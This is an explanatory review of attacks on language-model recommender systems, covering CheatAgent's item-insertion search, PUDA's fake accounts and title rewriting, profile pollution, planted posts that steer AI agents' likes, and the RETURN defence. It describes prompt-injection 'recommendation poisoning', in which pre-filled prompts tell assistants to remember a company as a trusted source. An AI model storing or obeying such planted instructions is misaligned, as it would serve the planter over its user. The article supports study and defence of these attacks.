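# Poisoned user histories in language-model recommender systems: the attacks and the retrieval-based defences

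## How language-model recommenders use a person's history

A recommender system is software that picks a few items a person is likely to want next from a large catalogue of films, songs or goods. It relies mainly on the person's history, the ordered list of items they have clicked, bought, watched or rated. Since about 2022 researchers have also built recommenders on large language models, which are programs that continue a text piece by piece. Such a system writes the history into a text prompt and takes the model's continuation as the recommendation.

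The user's history is part of the prompt, so anyone who can add items to the history can change the prompt. *CheatAgent* (Ning, Wang and colleagues, 2024) automated the search for the items that do the most harm. *Retrieval-Augmented Purifier for Robust LLM-Empowered Recommendation* (Ning, Fan and Li, 2025) proposed a defence called RETURN, which looks up how often other people consume items together and uses those counts to find and replace the items that do not fit. Judging either the attack or the defence requires knowing how the model uses the history.

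### From shared behaviour to a prompt

A conventional recommender needs no description of its items. If many people who bought a tent also bought a sleeping bag, the system can offer sleeping bags to the next person who buys a tent. This method is called collaborative filtering, and information drawn from many people's behaviour is called a collaborative signal. In matrix factorisation, a classic version, training assigns a vector (a list of numbers) to every user and every item, and the inner product of a user's vector and an item's vector estimates how much that user would like that item. Hua, Xu and colleagues (2023) point out in *How to Index Item IDs for Recommendation Foundation Models* that such a system usually has to score every candidate before it can sort them. Sequential recommenders also use the order of the history, since a phone case is a better recommendation just after someone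 buys a phone than a year before.

Geng, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Recommendation as Language Processing (RLP)*, recast the task as text. Their system, P5, fills a sentence template with a user number and the numbers of the items in the history. Xu, Hua and Zhang (2023), in *OpenP5*, then released an open platform for building recommenders of this type, with eleven templates for predicting the next item. One of these templates, filled in with invented numbers, gives this prompt:

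> What is the top recommended item for LastFM user_235 who interacted with LastFM item_1001, item_1002, item_1003, item_1017 ?

LastFM is a dataset of people's music listening. The expected output is the dataset's name and one item, such as "LastFM item_1018". An attack on the history adds one or more item numbers to the list, and nothing in the prompt distinguishes them from the rest.

The prompt contains only one person's behaviour, but the model's parameters hold the collaborative signal it learned from training on many users' prompts. The user number gives the model a second source of information about the person's taste, because the same number appeared in training.

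### P5: items as numbers

P5 starts from T5, a language model whose encoder turns the whole prompt into vectors and whose decoder then produces the output token by token. (A token is a word or a piece of one.) Geng and colleagues trained T5 further on five families of task, among them rating prediction, review summaries and next-item prediction. All of them share one loss function:

L = −Σⱼ log P(yⱼ | y₁ … yⱼ₋₁, x)

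Here x is the prompt and yⱼ is the j-th token of the correct answer. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the loss, which is low when the model gives the correct item a high probability. Geng and colleagues use beam search to get a ranked list instead of a single item, extending the twenty most probable partial outputs side by side.

Researchers hold back the last item of each user's history as the test. The hit ratio H@k is the share of test users whose actual next item is among the top k recommendations. If the actual next items of four users are at rank 1, rank 3, rank 8 and outside the top ten, H@5 is 2/4 = 0.50 and H@10 is 3/4 = 0.75. Normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) also takes account of the rank. With one correct item per user, a hit at rank r scores 1/log₂(r + 1), so the four users score 1, 0.5, 0.315 and 0, and NDCG@10 is their average, 0.454. NDCG@5 leaves out the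 hit at rank 8 and is 0.375. An attack that moves the correct item from rank 1 to rank 5 leaves H@5 unchanged but lowers that user's contribution to NDCG@5 from 1 to 0.387.

How items are numbered matters because T5's tokeniser breaks up the numbers, splitting "item_7391" into "item", "_", "73" and "91". Geng and colleagues add a shared vector to the four pieces to mark them as one name, but the pieces still recur in other names. Hua and colleagues observe that under random numbering, items 4332 and 4389 share the token "43" even if no customer ever took both, and that training cannot remove the overlap.

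Sequential numbering makes use of the overlap. It goes through the users one after another and gives each new item the next free number, so that neighbours in a history get neighbouring numbers. Items 1001 and 1002 then share the token "100", so the names themselves carry some collaborative signal. The scheme is crude, because the last new item of one user and the first of the next also get neighbouring numbers, and the order of the users affects the result. On Amazon's sports goods, H@5 ranged from 0.0214 to 0.0304 across different orderings. Hua and colleagues assign numbers from only the training part of each history. Otherwise the prompt would often give away the answer, because the item to be guessed would have the number right after the last one shown.

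A third scheme, collaborative numbering, groups items into clusters and sub-clusters by how often they appear in the same history, and names each item by its path through the clusters. Xu and colleagues compared all three schemes on T5. The figures below are H@5 with prompt templates the model saw in training. MovieLens-1M is a set of a million film ratings, and SASRec is a conventional sequential recommender.

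| Recommender | MovieLens-1M | Amazon Beauty | LastFM |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5, random numbers | 0.1098 | 0.0318 | 0.0156 |
| T5, sequential numbers | 0.1901 | 0.0457 | 0.0394 |
| T5, collaborative numbers | 0.2066 | 0.0421 | 0.0453 |
| T5, sequential numbers, no history in the prompt | 0.0310 | 0.0317 | 0.0376 |
| SASRec | 0.1078 | 0.0387 | 0.0505 |

The language model does much better than SASRec on films if its items are numbered well, but worse on music however they are numbered. Removing the user's history loses about five sixths of the hits on MovieLens-1M. On LastFM it seems to make almost no difference, though that may be due to the wording of the prompt: with a template held out of training, the LastFM score is 0.0404 with the history and 0.0128 without it.

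Judging by the published tables, the "P5" that later papers attack is probably this T5 version from OpenP5, not the 2022 original. Without an attack, the RETURN paper reports an H@5 of 0.0404 on LastFM with sequential numbers, 0.0128 on LastFM with random numbers and 0.1058 on MovieLens-1M with random numbers. All three equal the OpenP5 scores for the held-out template, which is the one in the example prompt above. The scores differ for MovieLens-1M with sequential numbers, where OpenP5 reports 0.1916 and the RETURN paper 0.2116. Some of these scores are low even before an attack. An H@5 of 0.0128 means that about one user in 78 finds the right item among the top five, so an attack can lower it only slightly and any measured recovery is fragile.

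### TALLRec: titles, and a yes or no

*TALLRec* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses a prompt that lists the titles a user liked and those the user disliked, followed by a new title and an instruction to predict whether the user will enjoy it. In the paper's sample prompt, the user liked *The Godfather* and disliked *Star Wars*, the new film is *Iron Man*, and the correct output is "No". A real prompt lists the ten items before the target, and a film rating above 3 counts as a like.

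The underlying model is LLaMA with 7 billion parameters, which Bao and colleagues fine-tuned with LoRA. LoRA freezes the original parameters and trains small added matrices, so the job fits on a single consumer graphics card. Without fine-tuning, general language models did about as well as guessing, and ChatGPT either declined to answer or predicted that the user would like everything.

A yes-or-no system produces no ranked list, so H@k does not apply. Bao and colleagues instead use the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen liked item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen disliked one. The score can be the probability that the model assigns to the word "Yes". Suppose two liked films score 0.9 and 0.6 and two disliked films score 0.7 and 0.2. The liked film scores higher in three of the four possible pairs (all but 0.6 against 0.7), so the AUC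 is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. TALLRec reached 0.672 on films after only 16 training examples and 0.720 after 256, while the best conventional model trained on the same 256 examples reached 0.542. Conventional recommenders are bound to do badly with so little data, so this result does not show that TALLRec would win with a full dataset.

TALLRec's format is less practical for studying attacks because it needs ratings to sort the history into likes and dislikes, and the LastFM and Taobao shopping datasets have none. Ning and colleagues therefore test their defence on TALLRec with only MovieLens-1M, but on P5 with three datasets. As a result, there is much less evidence on recommenders that use titles, such as TALLRec, than on those like P5.

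### Designs since then

P5 and TALLRec are now old systems. The larger P5 of 2022 has 223 million parameters, and TALLRec's LLaMA dates from early 2023. But their two ways of naming items still appear in Ning and colleagues' April 2025 classification, which divides language-model recommenders into those that use item numbers, those that use text, and hybrids of both. In the first group, newer systems learn an item's code from data instead of numbering items in sequence. Among the hybrids, LLaRA converts a conventional recommender's item vectors into a form the language model accepts as input and places them beside the titles.

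*Itemrag* (Kim, Lee and Kim, 2025) describes another common arrangement, in which the prompt contains the person's purchase history and a set of candidate items, and the model chooses among the candidates. Many such systems also retrieve the purchase histories of similar users and add them to the prompt, though the paper notes that these histories are often noisy too. Results on P5 do not show whether an inserted item does more or less harm in these systems. It may do less because the candidate list limits what the model can recommend, or more because it can also change which similar users the system retrieves.

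Kim and colleagues say language models are widely used as recommenders, but the attack and defence experiments use published datasets and copies of P5 and TALLRec that the researchers trained themselves. These experiments measure how a model behaves in a laboratory. A shop or streaming service with its own filters around the model could behave quite differently.

### Kinds of attack

Attacks on recommenders differ in when they happen. An inference-time attack, also called evasion, leaves the trained model as it is and changes the input, in this case the history of the person about to get a recommendation. The attacker does not need to break into the system. In the scenario Ning and colleagues consider, a seller posts a product with an enticing picture, people click on it even though it does not match their tastes, and the click enters their histories. Training-data poisoning plants fake users,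 interactions or item texts in the data from which the model learns. It affects people whose own histories are clean, but only after the operator has trained the model on the corrupted data.

Poisoning is the much older problem. In a shilling attack on collaborative filtering, the attacker opens many accounts and gives each a plausible history, typically some popular items and the item to be promoted. After the next round of training, the promoted item appears to share an audience with the popular ones, so it ranks higher in recommendations to people who like them. Ning and colleagues recount in *CheatAgent* that early attackers composed the fake profiles by rules of thumb or computed them from the model's gradients, which requires access to its inner workings. PoisonRec works without that access by using reinforcement learning to try out fake profiles and keep what works. Other attacks copy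 real users' profiles, on the reasonable assumption that these look more genuine than invented ones.

The RETURN paper blurs the distinction between poisoning training data and attacking a model at inference time. It proposes to purify "poisoned user profiles", a phrase kept in the abstract of the later journal version by Ning, Liu and Li in *ACM Transactions on Information Systems*. But every attack in the 2025 experiments happens at inference time, against a model trained on clean data, so a "poisoned" history here is one with inserted items. Ning and colleagues justify this restriction by arguing that poisoning works only through retraining, and that large language models are too costly to retrain often. That is plausible for very large models, but it applies poorly to the two models they attack: TALLRec trains on one graphics card with fewer than a hundred examples, and the small version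 of P5 has about 61 million parameters. If an operator does retrain on recent histories, an item inserted today becomes training data later.

Attackers also differ in their goals. An untargeted attack tries to make all of a person's recommendations worse. CheatAgent, an untargeted attack, looks for items to insert into a person's history that make L large, where L is the loss P5 is trained to minimise, averaged over the tokens of the answer. The attack budget Δ is the number of items the attacker may insert into one history. Ning and colleagues report the damage as the share of accuracy lost, so a fall in H@5 from 0.50 to 0.20 counts as 1 − 0.20/0.50 = 0.60.

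A promotion attack tries to get one chosen item shown to as many people as possible, which is usually what a dishonest seller wants. Such an attack barely changes accuracy measures. If the promoted item takes tenth place in every user's list, H@10 falls only by the share of users whose correct item was previously at rank 10, and H@5 does not change. A defence that restores H@5 after an untargeted attack may therefore still fail to stop a promotion attack.

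## Attacks that insert items into one person's history

### The attacker's problem

An attacker who can add a few items to a person's history has to decide which items to add and where to put them. In the CheatAgent paper, Ning and colleagues write this as an optimisation problem:

δ* = arg max L(X + δ, Y), with at most Δ insertions in δ

X is the prompt, which contains the history, and X + δ is the same prompt after the insertions. Y is the item the person takes next. L is the loss from P5's training, averaged over the tokens of Y. Suppose Y's name has four tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.5. The loss is then 0.69, and the whole name has a probability of about 0.06. If the insertions cut each token's probability to 0.1, the loss rises to 2.30 and the probability of the name falls to 0.0001. Other items will then probably replace Y in the top five.

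The paper expresses the limit Δ as a Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two strings differ. The experiments instead use Δ as a count of insertions, and nearly all of them set it to 3.

An attacker cannot try every combination, because inserting three films from a catalogue of 3,000 into a history of ten can produce almost eight trillion different histories. Someone with access to the model's parameters could narrow the search by computing gradients, which measure how the loss responds to small changes in the input. CheatAgent works without gradients and treats the recommender as a black box, meaning that the attacker can only send prompts and read the output probabilities.

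### How CheatAgent searches

CheatAgent picks the positions first and then looks for something to insert at each one. To find the positions, it hides one token of the prompt at a time behind a mask and measures the change in the loss:

Iᵢ = L(X with token i masked, Y) − L(X, Y)

If the loss is normally 2.0, and masking the fourth film raises it to 3.1 while masking the seventh raises it to 2.1, the films have influence scores of 1.1 and 0.1. The model relies heavily on the fourth film, so CheatAgent inserts an item next to it. Within a history, Ning and colleagues found that the attack worked better when they masked neighbouring items in pairs and inserted between them. On MovieLens-1M, this lowered H@5 to 0.0614, compared with 0.0697 when they masked items singly. They suggest that item order matters a lot to the model, which would explain why separating two influential neighbours does extra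 damage.

The attacker generates the candidates with a second language model, which in the experiments is another copy of T5. The attacker instructs this model to suggest items that the user would not want, and places an adjustable prefix before the instructions. The prefix is a short sequence of vectors that do not correspond to any words. CheatAgent starts with ten random prefixes and generates ten candidates from each. It tries all hundred candidates at the chosen position and keeps the prefix that produced the most damaging one.

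It then tunes that prefix. Each new candidate δᵢ gets a mark Tᵢ, which is +1 if the victim's loss is at least as high as the best value from the initial round and −1 if it is lower. CheatAgent adjusts the prefix to reduce the sum

Σᵢ Tᵢ · L_A(δᵢ)

where L_A(δᵢ) is the attacking model's own loss on the candidate, which is low when that model is likely to generate it. Reducing the sum makes damaging candidates more likely and the others less likely. The gradient runs only through the attacker's model, and the victim model contributes nothing but the plus and minus signs. Since a candidate has to match the best of a hundred to earn a plus, most marks are probably negative at first, and the early updates mainly steer the attacking model away from weak candidates. There are at most five updates.

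CheatAgent picks the candidate from the last batch with the highest value of L + 0.01 · Sim, where Sim is the cosine similarity between the original prompt and the altered one, according to a separate text-embedding model. Cosine similarity cannot exceed 1, so this term adds at most 0.01 and affects the choice only when candidates have nearly equal values of L. CheatAgent repeats the procedure for each position.

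For P5, the high similarity of the altered prompts is weak evidence that the attack is hard to detect, though Ning and colleagues take it as a sign of this. An embedding model trained on ordinary text has no information about which film "item_4332" is, so the similarity score for a prompt with that item added would be much the same whether or not the film fits the history. A detector that uses data on which films people watch together might flag the item.

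### How much damage the insertions do

The table gives H@5 for P5 with sequential numbers and three insertions. "Influential positions" are those found by masking.

| Insertions | MovieLens-1M | LastFM | Taobao |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2116 | 0.0404 | 0.1420 |
| Random items, random positions | 0.2051 | 0.0394 | 0.1250 |
| Random content, influential positions | 0.1733 | 0.0294 | 0.1258 |
| Chosen content, random positions | 0.1336 | 0.0193 | 0.1258 |
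| CheatAgent without prefix tuning | 0.0844 | 0.0138 | 0.1017 |
| CheatAgent | 0.0614 | 0.0119 | 0.0985 |

On films, inserting three random items reduces the recommender's hits by only 3%, while CheatAgent reduces them by 71%. A few irrelevant films evidently have little effect on the model, so the harm comes from which items the attacker chooses and where they are inserted. Choosing only the items reduces hits by 37%, and choosing only the positions reduces them by 18%. Choosing both reduces hits by more than the sum of these two reductions.

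The results on Taobao are less clear. Inserting random items already reduces hits by 12%, and choosing only the content or only the positions of the insertions reduces them no further. The full attack reduces them by 31%. The comparison is not quite fair, because CheatAgent can also insert words into the prompt template, whereas the random items all go into the history. Random words reduce hits by only 2% on Taobao, so CheatAgent's insertions into the template probably have little effect.

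Even without the elaborate tuning, the attack does most of its damage, removing 60% of the hits on MovieLens-1M and 28% on Taobao. A genetic algorithm, which mutates and recombines candidates and needs no attacking language model, lowered H@5 to 0.0829 on MovieLens-1M but only to 0.1294 on Taobao.

Random numbering makes noise more harmful. Inserting random items then reduces hits by 19% on MovieLens-1M and 18% on Taobao, while CheatAgent reduces them by 58% and 35%. CheatAgent's carefully chosen insertions are still two to three times as harmful, but an operator whose model uses random numbers would also have reason to worry about ordinary stray clicks.

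On LastFM with random numbers, CheatAgent barely works. H@5 falls from 0.0128 to 0.0101, while inserting random items raises it to 0.0156. The counts reconstructed from these rounded scores are 14 hits before the attack, 11 after it and 17 after random insertion, among roughly 1,090 test users. A difference of three users could easily be chance. A simpler attack, which uses the language model BERT to suggest insertions, left only about five hits. Ning and colleagues attribute CheatAgent's weak result to the recommender, which is nearly always wrong and so gives the attacker little feedback to learn from.

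They also report that CheatAgent lowers TALLRec's AUC on 1,000 users from MovieLens-1M. The weakness is therefore not limited to recommenders that identify items by number.

### Attacking the history alone

The original CheatAgent can change both the prompt's wording and the user's history, so its results do not show how much damage an attacker could do with the history alone. One of the simpler tests in the paper suggests that the wording matters little. When Ning and colleagues added "not" to P5's question, so that it asked which item was not the top recommendation, H@5 on MovieLens-1M fell only from 0.2116 to 0.1982. P5 seems to use the template to identify the task and hardly responds to its meaning.

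In the RETURN paper, Ning and colleagues test this more directly. They let CheatAgent insert only items into the history, because attackers and users normally have no access to the prompt template. With sequential numbers, H@5 falls to 0.0646 on MovieLens-1M, 0.0138 on LastFM and 0.0863 on Taobao. The first two scores are only slightly higher than those under the unrestricted attack. On Taobao, the restricted attack does more damage than the unrestricted one, which lowered H@5 only to 0.0985. The unrestricted attack can choose the same items, so it would do at least as much damage if CheatAgent found the best insertions. Most likely, the search falls well short of the optimum and sometimes wastes insertions on words.

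Even a single insertion can be very harmful. On LastFM with sequential numbers, the RETURN paper varies the attack budget from one item to five:

| Δ | H@5 | Share of hits lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0404 | none |
| 1 | 0.0183 | 55% |
| 2 | 0.0138 | 66% |
| 3 | 0.0138 | 66% |
| 4 | 0.0119 | 70% |
| 5 | 0.0119 | 70% |

Inserting one well-chosen item reduces the number of users with a hit from about 44 to 20, a drop of more than half. Inserting four more reduces it to 13, which adds only 15 percentage points to the drop. These counts are small, so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain, but the drop after the first item is large. Limiting how many items an outsider can add would therefore not protect a system like this one unless the limit were zero.

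Ning and colleagues say they use CheatAgent to simulate the worst case, but another attack in their paper does more damage on LastFM. That attack, labelled PA, also uses a language model to generate the insertions, and it lowers H@5 to 0.0064, less than half of CheatAgent's 0.0138. Results against CheatAgent therefore show how a defence copes with one strong attack, but they do not establish the most harm an attack could do.

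### What the attacker has to know

To run CheatAgent as published, an attacker needs the probability that the recommender assigns to each token of the correct item, as well as the ability to add a few items. The attack's loss depends on these probabilities, but a shop's website lists products without them.

The attacker also has to know the correct item, which in the experiments is the held-back last item of each history. An outsider does not know what a person will buy next. The attacker could use the system's own top recommendation instead, but even without an attack, P5's top five on MovieLens-1M misses the correct film for about four users in five. This might not matter to an attacker who only wants to change the recommendations. However, the published scores measure the loss of correct recommendations, and the attacker used the correct answers to cause that loss.

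CheatAgent needs about 490 queries for each history it alters. Testing 100 initial candidates at each of three positions takes 300 queries, and five rounds of tuning with ten candidates at each position take another 150, which leaves about 40 for the masking. In the laboratory, the whole process takes 4.5 seconds. On a live service, the attacker would have to change the person's record, request recommendations under that person's account and undo the change for each query. Hundreds of such changes in a row should be easy to notice.

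Finally, the attacker must be able to insert items into the middle of the history. A click normally adds an item at the end. Later clicks push it further back, but the attacker cannot choose which two items it ends up between. Much of the damage comes from choosing the positions well.

Ning and colleagues concede in an appendix that their assumptions are "slightly strong". They suggest that the attacker could be the recommender's owner, who wants to find its weaknesses before customers do. The assumptions are reasonable for an owner, who has the histories, the probabilities and plenty of past purchases to use as right answers. In that case, CheatAgent is a stress test. It shows that the model can fail badly on inputs that differ only slightly from normal ones, but not how often an outsider could produce such inputs.

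The RETURN paper says that its attack mirrors clickbait, in which a seller uses an enticing picture or title to win clicks. Clickbait does let outsiders add items to a person's history without technical skill, but sellers can only use their own products as bait. They cannot search the whole catalogue for the item that would most disrupt the model's recommendations for one particular customer, and people choose for themselves what to click. Most bait clicks may well do about as much harm as random insertions, which in the RETURN paper lower H@5 on LastFM from 0.0404 to 0.0376, though a particular bait item could happen to do more. Measuring the harm from clickbait would require inserting items that people really did click by mistake, and the published experiments use only random or optimised items.

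### Other ways into a history

Xing, Meng and colleagues (2013) showed in *Take This Personally* that third parties could exploit personalisation to promote a new YouTube video, an unpopular product on Amazon or a low-ranking website in Google's search results. They used cross-site request forgery, in which a person visits an unrelated web page that contains a hidden request to, for example, a video site. The person's browser sends the request with their login details, and the video site records a view that the person never intended. Unlike a clickbait seller, the attacker chooses exactly which item enters the history, and the victim may not notice.

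In these demonstrations, attackers inserted chosen items into real histories on major platforms without a password or access to the company's servers. *CheatAgent*'s assumption of write access is therefore less far-fetched than its other assumptions. The demonstrations are more than a decade old, though, so the same services may no longer be vulnerable.

Security researchers call this kind of attack profile pollution. Besides forged requests, *Defending Substitution-Based Profile Pollution Attacks on Sequential Recommenders* (2022) lists malware and web injection, in which the attacker alters a page on its way to the user. It also cites earlier work in which forged requests steered web advertising towards advertisers who paid more, so an attacker can profit from polluting a profile without having a product to sell.

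Papers on profile pollution assume attackers with different powers. *Black-Box Attacks on Sequential Recommenders via Data-Free Model Extraction* (2021) assumes that malware on the victim's device appends items to the history, and leaves writing the malware to cybersecurity specialists. A forged view can also only append items. The 2022 paper instead lets the attacker replace items anywhere in the sequence, provided the new history stays similar to the old one. This is a much stronger power because it means altering records that the service already holds. *Precision Profile Pollution Attack on Sequential Recommenders via Influence Function* (2024) treats inserting the same item over and over as a separate type of attack. Repetition takes little effort and no knowledge of the model, but a person who appears to view one product twenty times is easy to spot.

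An attacker may also be able to avoid making hundreds of queries per person by training a copy of the recommender and searching for harmful insertions on the copy, which provides all the probabilities and gradients the attacker wants. According to *Potent but Stealthy* (2025), earlier research found that such copies can closely match the original's behaviour even when the attacker has little or no user data. This would remove two of the main obstacles to an attack like CheatAgent. However, the findings concern conventional sequential recommenders, and the copy would still not reveal what a person is going to buy next.

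Most of these attacks aim to promote a chosen item, whereas CheatAgent tries to make recommendations worse overall. Promotion suits the methods available to outsiders, because the attacker knows the target item in advance and doesn't need to know the person's true next item.

Newer work also tries to make the inserted items look natural. Zhang et al. (2026), in *A Cognitive Distribution and Behavior-Consistent Framework for Black-Box Attacks on Recommender Systems*, argue that gradient-guided attacks tend to pick items that are close together in the model's vector space but make no sense as a person's behaviour, so modern defences can easily detect them. Their method combines gradients with collaborative signals to pick insertions that real users might have made. *Potent but Stealthy* uses reinforcement learning for the same purpose, rewarding the attacker for promoting the target and for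 keeping the altered histories statistically similar to genuine ones, with a small fixed limit on the number of changes. That attack alters histories in the training data, so it takes effect only after retraining, but the idea of choosing items that fit could also be used at inference time. CheatAgent, by contrast, requests items the user would not want, which probably makes its insertions easier to detect with data on what people consume together.

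### When the user is an AI agent

Some people now let language-model agents run their social-media accounts. Such an agent reads a feed and likes posts on its owner's behalf, and the platform uses that history of likes to choose the next posts. *The Like Trap* (Xing, He and Li, 2026) studied how an attacker could exploit this loop without access to the history. The attacker only publishes posts, and the agent adds them to its own history by liking them.

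The experiments use OASIS, a simulated social network. Its recommender is not a language model that reads a prompt, so the attack differs from CheatAgent in that respect. It turns the user's biography and every post into vectors and scores each post p for user u as follows:

s(u, p) = sim(u, p) × (1 + average of sim(p, q) over recently liked posts q)

Here sim is cosine similarity, and by default the average covers the five latest likes. A post scores well if it resembles both the biography and the user's recent likes.

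The attacker plants posts in five stages. Posts in the first stage closely match the biography, and each later stage drifts a little further from it while staying close to the stage before. Suppose an ordinary post needs a similarity of 0.80 to the biography to make the shortlist, and a planted post has only 0.68. Without any likes, the planted post misses the shortlist. Now suppose the agent has liked five planted posts from the previous stage, which have a similarity of 0.70 to the biography and 0.95 to the new post. The new post scores 0.68 × (1 + 0.95) = 1.33. In the paper's simplified geometry, the ordinary post has a similarity of 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.56 to the liked posts, so it scores 0.80 × (1 + 0.56) = 1.25. The planted post ranks above it, and if the agent likes the planted post, the next stage gets the same advantage.

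An attacker can use the loop to pull the feed only a limited distance from the person's interests. Let σ* be the similarity that an ordinary post needs and σ the similarity of the planted posts. Even if consecutive planted posts are almost identical, a planted post scores at most about 2σ, while the ordinary post scores σ*(1 + σ*σ). The planted post can therefore outrank the ordinary one only if σ is at least σ*/(2 − σ*²), which is 0.59 when σ* is 0.80.

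Xing and colleagues tested 50 user profiles for 400 rounds each. They added 200 planted posts to 2,000 ordinary ones all at once. The attacker knew the user's biography but not which language model ran the agent. They tried six models, including GPT-5.4, DeepSeek v4 pro and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8b. Posts from the final stage first filled half of the ten-post feed after an average of about 180 to 250 rounds, depending on the model. Between 48 and 68 of the planted posts reached the shortlist even though their similarity to the biography was too low to get them there on its own, and the agents liked 32 to 57 of these.

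The attack worked even when an agent liked planted and ordinary posts at similar rates, as GPT-5.4-nano did. GPT-5.4 liked planted posts more often, at rates of 7% to 11%, compared with 6% for ordinary posts. In a further test with OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, planted posts again took up a large part of the feed, even though the researchers reset the agent's memory after every round.

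The results give less support to the theory behind the stages. When the attacker planted only final-stage posts, 40 of the 50 users still saw at least some of them. Adding earlier stages raised that number to all 50, so the earlier stages help but are often unnecessary. The researchers built the planted posts from ordinary ones, and they suggest that likes for those ordinary posts were enough to make the recommender show the final-stage posts.

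The simulation also favours the attacker in some ways. Xing and colleagues removed the effects of popularity and recency, so no viral or breaking stories could push the planted posts out of the feed. Roughly one post in eleven was planted, far more than anyone could manage across a whole platform, although it might be possible within a narrow topic. Xing and colleagues note that other types of recommender would have different weaknesses.

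### Planted memories in AI assistants

A chatbot's memory can also serve as a user history. The chatbot may store notes on the user's preferences, rather than a list of clicks, and use them when the user asks what to buy or whom to trust. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that companies had begun planting such notes to promote themselves, and named the practice "AI recommendation poisoning".

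The attack usually starts with a "Summarize with AI" button on a company's website, which opens the user's assistant with a pre-filled prompt. The prompt contains the expected request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saves that instruction to its memory, it can influence answers weeks later in unrelated conversations. The attacker needs only one click from the user and doesn't have to know anything about the model, the user's existing history or what the user will want in future.

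Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in emailed links. The companies were real businesses in fields such as finance, health and law, and one sold security products. Free tools can add the buttons to a website, and their makers advertise them as a way to get a brand into AI assistants' memory.

This is better evidence of motive than anything in the laboratory studies, because these companies were actually trying to influence recommendations. It is much weaker evidence of harm, because Microsoft counted attempts and did not measure how often an assistant stored the note or how far its recommendations then changed. Microsoft also says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in multiple cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier.

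Microsoft advises users to review their assistant's saved memories and delete any they do not recognise. It also suggests that companies search their email for assistant links containing words such as "remember" or "trusted source". This should catch the current prompts, but attackers could easily avoid it by rephrasing them. Counts of which items people consume together cannot help detect a planted memory, because it is a sentence and does not appear in anyone's purchase history.

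## Attacks on the training data, and training-time defences

False examples in the training data can affect every user, unlike a click planted in one person's history. They usually come from fake accounts. If the recommender uses item titles, a seller can also rewrite a product's title to promote it.

### What a model learns from fake accounts

Training raises the probability of the item that came next in each account's history, whether the account is real or fake. Suppose 190 real customers have much the same history, ending in a popular lipstick, and none of them bought a certain eyebrow pencil next. An attacker opens ten accounts, gives them that history, and then buys the pencil on each. If the model cannot tell the 200 histories apart, its loss is lowest when it gives the pencil a probability of 10/200, or 5%.

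The pencil's rank then depends on what the real customers bought. If all 190 bought different items, each of those items gets 0.5% and the pencil ranks first. If they split evenly between ten products, each of those gets 9.5% and the pencil ranks eleventh. Fake accounts therefore work best where there are few real customers or their purchases vary widely.

A language model also applies what it has learned about one title to similar titles, so it may recommend a rarely bought product because its title resembles those of popular products. Attackers can exploit this by rewriting titles, though doing so would have no effect on the P5 prompts described earlier, which contain only item numbers.

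### PUDA: promoting an item without knowing the prompt

CheatAgent needs the prompt and the model's output probabilities. *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes PUDA, an attack that needs neither. The attacker sees part of the platform's interaction data, such as public reviews, and can open some fake accounts and request a limited number of recommendations.

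The attacker first tries to infer the hidden prompt. GPT-4o receives example histories, each with the item that came next, and proposes instructions that could have produced those items. The attacker gives each instruction to a substitute model and counts how often the model predicts the right item. In the next round, GPT-4o combines the two best instructions and rewords some of the others, while the best one stays unchanged. The search ends when the top score stops improving.

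An instruction gets a high value on this score if it helps to predict what people buy, even if it doesn't resemble the platform's own wording. The search may therefore find a prompt that works well but isn't the one the platform uses. That may be enough, since for P5 at least, the output hardly changed when Ning and colleagues reversed the meaning of its question.

The attacker also trains the substitute model on the real recommender's output. The attacker alters the observed histories by swapping items, deleting items or cutting out a stretch, then queries the real system with each altered history and uses the recommendations as extra training examples. This takes at least one query per observed history, or about 8,000 queries if the attacker sees a fifth of the users in the Amazon-Beauty dataset. On a live shop, the attacker would presumably also need an account with each altered history,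 but Zhao and colleagues do not count these accounts in the attacker's budget.

Next comes the title. GPT-4o studies the titles of popular items and of items that the substitute recommends often, and rewrites the target's title in the same style. Two limits are meant to keep the meaning intact. The cosine similarity between the embeddings of the old and new titles must be at least 0.9, and the words must overlap enough:

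overlap = words in both titles / distinct words in either title

The minimum overlap is 0.7 for beauty products and 0.3 for books and games, which have shorter titles. In the paper's example, "Sorme Water Proof Eyebrow Pencil Soft Gray" becomes "Sorme Eyebrow Pencil - Waterproof, Long-Wearing Soft Gray, 0.04 oz". By a simple count, the two titles share five of eleven distinct words, so their overlap is 0.45, well below the 0.7 minimum. If no attempt passes within a fixed number of rounds, the procedure keeps the best one, which may be what happened here.

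Finally, the attacker writes the fake histories. Each starts with a popular item and is extended one item at a time. The candidates are the substitute's top recommendations, the target items and the most popular items in the catalogue. At each step, the attacker adds the candidate that brings the text embedding of the whole history closest to the average embedding of real histories. This is meant to place the target beside popular items in a history that looks ordinary. However, the published selection rule has no term that favours the target, so a target is added only if its title happens to bring the history closest to the average.

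### How many people PUDA reaches

Zhao and colleagues attacked SPRec, a recommender they built on a 3-billion-parameter LLaMA model. The attacker's substitute model was a 1-billion-parameter LLaMA trained on 20% of the real interactions. The attacker added fake accounts equal to 2% of the number of users, each with as many interactions as the average user. The targets were five of the least popular items in each dataset. H@k is the share of users who get a target item among their top k recommendations. The last column converts these percentages into numbers of users, assuming that every user in the dataset took part in the test.

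| Dataset and list length | No attack | PUDA | People reached, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon-Beauty, top 10 | 0.0105% | 0.0405% | 4 and 16 |
| Amazon-Beauty, top 50 | 0.0317% | 0.0927% | 13 and 37 |
| Goodreads, top 10 | 0% | 0% | 0 and 0 |
| Goodreads, top 50 | 0% | 0.0657% | 0 and 4 |
| Steam, top 10 | 0% | 0.0105% | 0 and 3 |
| Steam, top 50 | 0.0843% | 0.1635% | 25 and 49 |

The paper describes the result on Amazon-Beauty as roughly a 3.9-fold improvement in exposure. In absolute terms, the attack put a target item into the top ten recommendations for about 12 more people out of 40,226. It used about 805 fake accounts, or about 67 for each additional person.

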